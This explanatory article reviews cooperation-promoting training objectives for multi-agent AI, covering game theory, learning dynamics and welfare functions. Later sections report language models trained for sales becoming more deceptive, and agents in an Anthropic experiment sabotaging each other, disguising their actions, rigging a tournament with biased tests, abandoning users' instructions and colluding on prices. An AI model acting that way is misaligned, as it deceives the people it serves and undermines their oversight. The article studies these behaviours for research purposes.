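# Training objectives that reduce destructive competition among AI agents and developers

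## What are cooperation-promoting objectives, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Cooperation-promoting objectives are training goals that developers use to bring a group of AI agents to an outcome that is better for all of them than the one they reach when each pursues only its own reward. An agent here is any automated system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a self-driving car, a trading program, or a language model that negotiates on a customer's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most of these objectives come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

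Cooperation-promoting objectives are meant to reduce destructive competition, which is rivalry whose outcome is worse for every competitor than another they could have reached, or which harms people outside it. Katja Grace and her co-authors give an example in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a 2024 reference page on one way AI might threaten humanity's survival. A company could switch to a less dangerous pesticide, but the switch would raise its costs, and buyers would move to a seller who still uses the cheap one. AI could increase this pressure, since firms could use it to find pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace back to them. The page also gives reasons for doubt. AI might also ease such dynamics, because racing depends on some uncertainty about who will win, and better information about who is ahead in an arms race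 can make the race less intense. And AI Impacts knows of no case in which dynamics of this kind endangered humanity as a whole. Harms like those in the pesticide case are still serious, though, and the technical work does not depend on a threat to humanity's survival.

### Policies and returns

Agents learning side by side are usually modeled as players in a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines this game with N agents and a set of possible states of the world. At each time step t, the world is in some state s, and every agent i picks an action aᵢ. The joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a), and each agent receives a numerical reward rᵢ(s, a). Agents often see only part of the state.

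An agent's policy, πᵢ, is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θᵢ, and training means changing θᵢ. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and the expected return under the joint policy π = (π₁, …, π_N) is

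Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

An agent that earns 3 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has a return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

With one agent, the clear aim of training is to find the policy with the highest return. With several, agent i's return Vᵢ depends on every agent's policy, and those policies keep changing. The simplest response is self-interested training, often called naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward alone and treats the others as part of the environment.

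### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A small game shows what can go wrong. Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for the row agent either way, and the column agent has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each.

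Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Formally, π is an equilibrium when Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 helps both agents. The lopsided outcomes are Pareto-efficient because any move away from 5, 0 leaves the lone defector worse off. Since Pareto efficiency permits this kind of exploitation, an objective that aims at efficiency needs a further rule for choosing among the efficient outcomes.

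The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party has some reason to defect even though all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard definition with four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector (here 3, 1, 5 and 0). Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 > 5). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

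The Prisoner's Dilemma gives agents two motives to defect, fear and greed, while the Stag Hunt and Chicken each give only one. In the Stag Hunt, with payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the motive is fear. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but it is hard to reach when each agent doubts the other. In Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, the motive is greed, and in the two stable outcomes (leaving random choice aside) one agent gives way to the other. It matters which dilemma an experiment contains, because a remedy that builds trust may be enough in a Stag Hunt but useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

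Real dilemmas rarely consist of a single choice between two actions, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting. The researcher plays the policies against each other, records the long-run returns, and checks whether these satisfy the inequalities above. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, the researcher also has to choose a threshold, such as a certain rate of attacks on the other player. Du and colleagues extend the definition to larger groups, where it also matters how many agents must cooperate together before each of them does better than agents do when everyone defects.

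When two agents interact repeatedly rather than once, each can base its choice on what the other did before, which can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so agents won't necessarily learn to cooperate.

### Where there is something to gain from cooperating

Only some interactions between agents call for a special objective. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) order games by how far the players' interests coincide. At one end are games of pure common interest, often called team games, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. At the other end are games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss; in the zero-sum case, the payoffs add up to zero. All the games in between are mixed-motive games.

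In a team game, an agent that maximises its own reward also maximises the group's. Learning can still be hard because a shared reward does not show which agent's actions produced it, but there is no conflict of interest for a new objective to remove. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players cannot gain jointly, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Only in mixed-motive games can players who pursue separate rewards all end up with less than they could have had.

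Du and colleagues use a football team to show how easily a team game can become a social dilemma. Players who care only about winning are in a team game. If the club also pays each player a bonus for the goals they score, their motives become mixed, because a player may now shoot when a pass would be better. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player's incentive directly opposes the team's, and the players face a social dilemma.

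Most interactions involve mixed motives, meaning that the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. If each player's outcomes are ranked from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third. AI research had nonetheless leaned toward games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In a rough keyword analysis of citations, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers gave about 10 to 15 per cent of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent papers. They suggest that researchers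 may have favoured two-player zero-sum games because these have well-defined solutions that computers can find efficiently.

### Agents in use and the developers behind them

Deployed agents that act for different principals can compete destructively. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a car in heavy traffic needs to cross several lanes, and a second car would make room if the first could commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Without that commitment, both may lose time. Critch and Krueger (2020) give a more damaging example in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing owners.

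Competition also occurs between developers, the companies and laboratories that build and train the systems. Each may cut back on precautions for fear that a rival will beat it. The payoffs have the same structure as those in competition between agents, but developers are organisations, and training does not set their goals. Changing a purchasing agent's reward changes what the agent does, but not what is profitable for the company that sells it.

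The two levels affect each other. If a developer sells cooperative agents while its rivals sell selfish ones, its customers may get the 0 in a 5, 0 outcome. Developers can then face their own Prisoner's Dilemma when deciding whether to adopt a cooperative objective, even if they would all prefer a market in which all agents cooperate.

Making each agent more faithful to its own principal does not help either. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" problems, between a principal and an agent, from "horizontal" problems, between parties who each count in their own right. AI alignment research deals with the vertical kind. Suppose the payoffs in the table above exactly reflect what two customers want, and each customer has a perfectly loyal agent. In a single encounter, the agents still defect, and each customer gets 1.

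### How the research programme began

Social scientists and biologists had studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly with small payoff tables. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued that multi-agent research should also address mixed motives. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning, and found that self-interested learners became more aggressive as food grew scarce. They wanted to know what social effects a given learning rule produces. In much of the later work, researchers look for learning rules that produce better social effects.

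Two long research agendas from 2020 gave that work its wider motivation. Critch and Krueger published theirs in June, starting from the risk of human extinction. They observe that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had considered one person delegating to one system, and argue that this situation would not last. They expect that once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control, its creators will have reason to copy and sell it, and other groups will try to replicate it. A catastrophe could then result from interactions among many systems, even if no single system was at fault.

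Critch and Krueger present arguments for and against the need to prepare for this in advance. The hopeful case rests on successes of ordinary diplomacy and engineering, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. The opposing case cites the flash crash and the First World War, when weapons had advanced faster than commanders' thinking. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which pattern AI will follow and recommend technical preparation as a precaution. One of their 29 research directions is planning for people who disagree, which builds on an earlier theorem by Critch and Stuart Russell about plans that are Pareto-efficient according to parties with different beliefs.

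Dafoe and colleagues followed in December with a broader case, covering problems from traffic to pandemic preparedness. They proposed "Cooperative AI" as a separate field and named four capabilities it should study: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. They also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites the December agenda and two successors, a 2021 *Nature* article by Dafoe and others and a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report on multi-agent risks.

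### Four families of remedy

The proposals differ in which part of the learning problem they alter.

| Family | What changes | What it assumes | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint welfare objective | The agents, or one system acting for everyone, maximise a welfare function that combines all the returns into one number | The parties accept the same function and a common scale for their payoffs, and someone can train every agent on it | If the function is the sum, mutual cooperation scores 6, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2 |
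| Prosocial reward | Each agent's training reward includes the payoffs of others, or a penalty for unequal payoffs | The trainer can observe the others' payoffs, and partners do not exploit the agent's concern for them | If each agent adds 0.8 of its partner's payoff to its own, cooperating beats defecting by 5.4 to 5 against a cooperator and by 4 to 1.8 against a defector |
| Opponent shaping | The agent keeps its own reward but takes account of how its actions change what others learn | The agents interact repeatedly, the others are still learning, and the agent can estimate how | The payoffs stay as they are; a partner that defects meets retaliation and learns that cooperating pays more over time |
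| Side payments or contracts | The game gains new actions, such as paying another agent or signing an agreement | Payments go through and agreements bind | If a lone defector owes its victim 3, the 5, 0 outcome becomes 2, 3, and cooperating is the better choice in every case |

Du and colleagues divide the field a little differently. They put reputation and social norms in a separate class, and they discuss shared rewards under team games rather than as a remedy for mixed motives.

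A developer's choice among these approaches depends largely on who has to take part. A joint welfare objective requires all the parties, or someone with authority over them all. One developer can adopt a prosocial reward alone, but with the weight of 0.8 in the table, its agent cooperates even with a selfish partner and receives 0. Opponent shaping requires the least goodwill, since an agent that learns this way still maximises its own return, but it depends more on the agent's model of its partners. Contracts also leave selfish agents selfish, and shift the difficulty to whoever must enforce the contract.

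### Measuring cooperation

Nearly all experiments in mixed-motive games report the collective return, which is the sum of all agents' returns. Some papers use the average instead, which ranks outcomes the same way when the number of agents is fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the collective return is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one agent exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. Because 5 is close to 6, the collective return can be high even when one agent is exploited.

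The sum also depends on how each agent's reward is scaled. Multiplying the column agent's payoffs by ten changes neither agent's incentives nor which outcomes are efficient, but mutual cooperation then totals 33, while the outcome in which the column agent exploits the row agent totals 50. Designers choose the scale in a simulated world, but real principals may not have an agreed scale.

Researchers often add a measure of equality, defined as one minus the Gini coefficient, the index economists use for unequal incomes:

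E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| ) / ( 2N²Ū ),

where Uᵢ is agent i's return and Ū is the average. Equal returns give E = 1. The 5, 0 outcome gives E = 0.5, the lowest value possible for two agents with no negative returns. Mutual defection scores a perfect 1, because both agents are equally badly off, so equality means little unless the collective return stands beside it. Beyond these two measures practice is uneven. Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, many yardsticks that fit only one task, and substantial variation in reported results even for the same algorithm on the same task.

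Exploitability is how much a selfish partner can gain at an agent's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects against an agent that always cooperates earns 5 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the agent's payoff falls from 3 to 0. An agent that always defects never gives its partner more than 1, so it is safe from exploitation but useless as a partner. A good agent should cooperate with those who cooperate and lose little to those who do not. Self-play, in which an agent meets only copies of itself, cannot distinguish a good agent from one that always cooperates, because both earn 3 every round. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to test them with a partner trained to exploit them.

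## Why does ordinary training lead agents into destructive competition?

Self-interested training raises an agent's own return without accounting for harm to others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough to move two agents from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though each update would raise the agent's own payoff if its partner's policy stayed the same.

### How learning leads to mutual defection

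Suppose the row agent cooperates with probability p and the column agent with probability q. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one agent exploits the other), the row agent's expected payoff is

V = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

A learning agent usually adjusts each of its parameters in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which its expected payoff changes as that parameter increases. The only parameter here is p, and the gradient is

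∂V/∂p = −(1 + q).

Because q lies between 0 and 1, the gradient always lies between −2 and −1, so the row agent learns to cooperate less whatever its partner does. It learns this fastest when its partner always cooperates, because it gains the most by exploiting that partner. The column agent's gradient is −(1 + p), so it also learns to cooperate less.

The next table shows two agents that start by always cooperating. At each update, each agent changes its probability of cooperating by 0.1 times the gradient.

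| Updates so far | Each agent's probability of cooperating | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the first update, each agent cuts its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.8. Each would now earn 3.4 if its partner had not changed, but because both made the same cut, each earns 2.76. The next gradient still lowers the probability of cooperating, because it measures only the effect of the agent's own choice, and the agent would still earn more by cooperating less if its partner did not change.

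The gradient leaves out the effect on the partner. As the row agent cooperates more, its own payoff falls at a rate of 1 + q, which is at most 2, while the column agent's payoff rises at a rate of 4 − q, which is at least 3. The sum of both payoffs therefore rises at a rate of 3 − 2q, which is always positive. An agent trained on that sum would learn to cooperate from any starting point.

Smaller steps or longer training would not help the self-interested pair. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) proved that, in any game with two players and two actions, gradient learners taking very small steps either settle on a Nash equilibrium or get average payoffs that match those of some Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both agents end up with a payoff of 1. The proof assumes that each player knows the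 payoffs and can see how often the other cooperates. Agents that learn from experience must estimate the gradient, which adds noise but does not change its direction on average.

The same formula gives a more hopeful result for the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs given earlier, the gradient is 2q − 1, which is positive when the partner cooperates more than half the time. Two agents that both start with a cooperation probability above one half learn to cooperate fully, and two that start below it learn to defect. Self-interested training can therefore solve a dilemma in which the only obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner will defect, if both agents are likely enough to cooperate at the start.

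### Why repetition does not solve the problem

Repeated play gives agents a selfish reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish defection later. Eduardo Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works this out for the same payoffs. Suppose both agents follow "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5.

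Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, punishes less and so requires more patience, sustaining cooperation only when γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, an agent facing it earns 7.81 by alternating between defecting and cooperating, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. Under either strategy, the agents must remember something about earlier rounds. If their policies ignore the past, neither can punish the other, and they have the same incentive to defect as in a single-round game.

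Cooperation is then one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem of game theory, if the agents are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each agent more than 1 can result from some equilibrium. That includes 3 and 3, but also 4.3 and 1.01. The equilibrium that a pair of learners will reach depends on their learning rule, memory, discount factor and starting point.

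The other difficulty is that the partner is learning too. Against a partner that always plays tit-for-tat, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with two states, since it only needs to know whether the partner will cooperate next. At γ = 0.8, standard methods would find steady cooperation, which is worth 15.0, compared with 13.9 for alternating and 9.0 for constant defection. But in joint training no partner starts with tit-for-tat or keeps one policy. If partners begin by acting roughly at random, their next move does not depend on what the agent just did. Defecting against them earns a higher reward and brings no punishment, so both agents can learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate.

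James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how strongly a partner must reciprocate for a selfish agent to learn to cooperate more. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The partner's reciprocity, r, is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the agent c and brings back br, so the agent learns to cooperate more only when r is greater than c/b. If c is half of b, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

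Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 selfish agents, each of which played all the others and followed its own gradient. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they all ended up defecting unconditionally. When their learning rates varied widely, they settled on "generous tit-for-tat", which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and payoffs came close to the best possible for the group. In both cases agents first became less forgiving. When rates varied, the slow learners kept more of their initial reciprocity during this phase, which left enough reciprocating partners to make cooperation advantageous.

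This result shows that selfish learning does not always end in defection, though it depends on a large population and on agents that can compute their exact gradients. Pairs of learners have done worse. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) uses an idealised model of two agents that remember one round, occasionally act at random, and repeatedly switch to their best response to each other. For a limited range of discount factors, one quarter of the possible starting points lead to grim trigger and the rest lead to defection. Outside that range, they all lead to defection. A modified version does better, but at most three quarters of its starting points lead to grim trigger.

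### Scarcity and aggression in simulated worlds

Cooperating and defecting are equally easy to carry out in a payoff table, but in the 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues, agents in two small grid worlds had to learn how to do each.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Each player was trained to maximize its own reward, using its own neural network to estimate the return from each action.

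After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. Most of the settings that met Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sequential social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive player could take all the apples if its rival was peaceful. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

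In the second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are that close. The wolves learned to hunt together more often as this group reward or the distance increased.

In both of these worlds, agents with a higher discount factor, meaning they gave more weight to future rewards, defected more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a higher discount factor helps cooperation because it makes future punishment matter. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, removing a rival takes time now and brings rewards only later, so more patient agents are more willing to do it. Making agents more patient to encourage cooperation could therefore make them more aggressive.

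Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. These networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units, so the experiments are better evidence about how incentives shape learning than about how present-day agents behave.

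### Language models trained to win an audience

A company can train a language model directly on whether its messages win customers. The people harmed may then be the customers, who are outside the contest between sellers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such contests, in which models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people commented on them and chose one. Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, played each person from a short biography.

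El and Zou trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model only on the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for false or harmful content.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. Only the social media figures come from the same training run. The sales figures combine Llama's gain under rejection fine-tuning with its increase in deception under text feedback, and the election figures combine Llama's gain with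 Qwen's increase in disinformation. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same run.

| Contest | Model and training | Win rate above 50% (points) | Share of messages with false content, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
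| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

False content usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. But false content started from a low level in most cases, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

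The sales results also suggest that sellers might gain little from this in the end. Each trained Llama model beat the untrained one by about 6 points, but the two trained models split 50.48 to 49.52 against each other. Once both sellers have trained, their advantages nearly cancel, while customers still face slightly more misrepresentation. However, El and Zou did not test a full race, because no model trained against a rival that was also learning.

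The main reason for caution is that the audience was simulated. El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the pitch from the Llama model trained on text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and spent no money. Real customers might also recognise a false claim, check it elsewhere, or punish the seller for it later.

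El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populist rhetoric in elections by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%. The evidence is therefore stronger for increases in sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric than for a rise in every kind of harm.

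### General post-training and repeated games

Language models can also become less cooperative through training that involves no rival or market. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 21 released checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, across seven model lineages with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each lineage included a base model trained only to predict text, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards.

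Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. In the donation game, each of three players could give up some of its payoff to benefit the other two. In other games, players shared a resource, contributed to a common pool, or waited for someone to volunteer. The models were told to earn as much as possible in the long run and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In the donation game, that chance is high enough for players to sustain cooperation at every payoff tested by using grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting in every later round.

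Liu and colleagues found that in the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, showing models forty past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning, and 11 points after preference or reward training. With the longer history, cooperation rose in five of the seven base models but fell in all seven lineages after each later stage of training. The difference between the two later stages was small enough that it could be due to chance.

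A longer record could hurt cooperation if one model responds to a past defection by no longer cooperating, its partner responds in the same way, and neither starts again. Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, and some of their other results fit it. When they told models that the current round was the last, showing past records still reduced average contributions to the common pool, even though there was no later round to influence.

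None of the models had trained on these games, so the study shows an effect of general post-training and does not show what self-interested training would do to them. Piche and co-authors tested self-interested training more directly by training language models to maximize their own rewards.

The comparison with base models can also mislead. With forty rounds visible, base models cooperated about 54% of the time in the donation game, compared with about 14% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after preference or reward training. But the base models' rate barely changed when the benefit of cooperating changed, so some of their cooperation may have had little to do with the payoffs. Later training did not always reduce cooperation. In one lineage that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of instruction-following training raised it again, although a longer history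 still reduced cooperation more than in the base model.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict because their principals want different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for up to four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

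The three agents could not all succeed, but they could all do worse than necessary if they spent hours undoing each other's work and left the program unusable. Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then began to sabotage one another by shutting down each other's work, blocking each other's access and disguising what they were doing.

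Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going when the episode ended.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of episodes with Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

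The 98% figure counts only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and later reversed this as part of a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force more quickly. In the same article, capable agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk, but they all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Communication does not always hurt the agents themselves, though, since they used it to collude in a separate pricing game.

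The agents' conflicting goals in these episodes came from their instructions, not from self-interested training. But the episodes do show that ordinary training had not prepared several of the models to handle such a conflict well. A truce also doesn't always serve the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a tournament that would compare how well the program ran in each language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

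## What should a system maximise when it serves several people who disagree?

The three Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment fought because each served a different user. A single system serving all three users would have had no rival to sabotage, but someone would have had to choose a welfare function to weigh the users' wishes against each other.

Suppose a system serves two people and can carry out one of three plans. The first gives them payoffs of 10 and 0, the second 6 and 3, and the third 4 and 4. All three plans are Pareto-efficient, because switching from any one to another helps one person and hurts the other. A different plan scores highest under each of three common welfare functions.

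| Welfare function | What the system maximises | (10, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Both payoffs added together | 10 | 9 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Nash product | Both payoffs multiplied together | 0 | 18 | 16 | (6, 3) |
| Maximin | The smaller payoff | 0 | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |

All three plans are efficient, so the designer needs another basis for choosing between them. One way is to weight each person's payoff and have the system maximise the weighted sum. If the first person's payoff has weight w and the second person's has 1 − w, the system chooses (10, 0) when w is above 3/7, (6, 3) when w is between 1/3 and 3/7, and (4, 4) when w is below 1/3.

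The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement, which the table takes to be 0. If the second person could get 2 without an agreement, they would refuse (10, 0). The gains from the other two plans would be (6, 1) and (4, 2), with products of 6 and 8, so the system would choose (4, 4). A person with a better fallback therefore gets a better deal, which is realistic in a negotiation but harder to call fair if the fallback comes from wealth or power.

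When a single system serves several people, one designer picks the function it maximises for all of them. Agents trained separately may learn different standards of fairness, which adds another source of conflict.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the weighted sum that does not assume it from the start. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with three assumptions:

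- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
- Society's ranking of prospects also follows expected utility.
- If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, society does too, and if someone also finds it better, society finds it better. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out).

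The main step uses two coin tosses. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which toss takes place. By the Pareto principle, society doesn't care either. If V is the value society puts on an outcome, with V = 0 when both get coconuts, then

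½ V(apple, strawberry) = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people what they like is the sum of a part that depends on Ann's fruit and a part that depends on Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend this to a weighted sum of utilities for any number of people.

Someone who cares about equality can object to treating the two tosses alike, because the first always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always leaves one better off than the other. A system that maximises the expected value of the smaller payoff would prefer the first toss even though neither person does, so it would violate the Pareto principle.

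The designer could instead apply maximin to each person's expected payoff. The two tosses then rank equally, but this rule breaks a different assumption. It ranks giving the only good fruit to Ann and giving it to Bob as equally bad, yet ranks tossing a coin between them as better than either. Under expected utility, a gamble between two equally good options can't be better than both. The Nash product of expected payoffs conflicts with expected utility in the same way. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that preferring the coin toss is reasonable because it gives both people a fair chance, and on that view society's ranking should not follow expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the Nash product or maximin, but a designer who uses either has to give up one of its assumptions.

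Amartya Sen raised the different objection that the utilities in the theorem come from how people rank gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose the payoffs in the table measure well-being and each person's utility is its square root, so an extra unit of well-being adds more utility for someone who has little. The three plans then have total utilities of 3.16, 4.18 and 4.00, and a system that maximises the sum chooses (6, 3). If utility is the logarithm of well-being, the sum ranks plans exactly as the Nash product does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters because it links the right attitude towards inequality with the right attitude towards risk. If people should avoid double-or-quits gambles with their own well-being, society should give priority to people who are worse off.

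### Eliciting and comparing what people want

A system also needs to know each person's utilities. The standard method is to ask people about gambles. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and would be equally happy with an apple or with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. An apple then has utility 0.6 on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. This scale compares outcomes only for Ann. It doesn't show whether a banana matters more to her than to Bob, which a system must know to add their utilities in a weighted sum.

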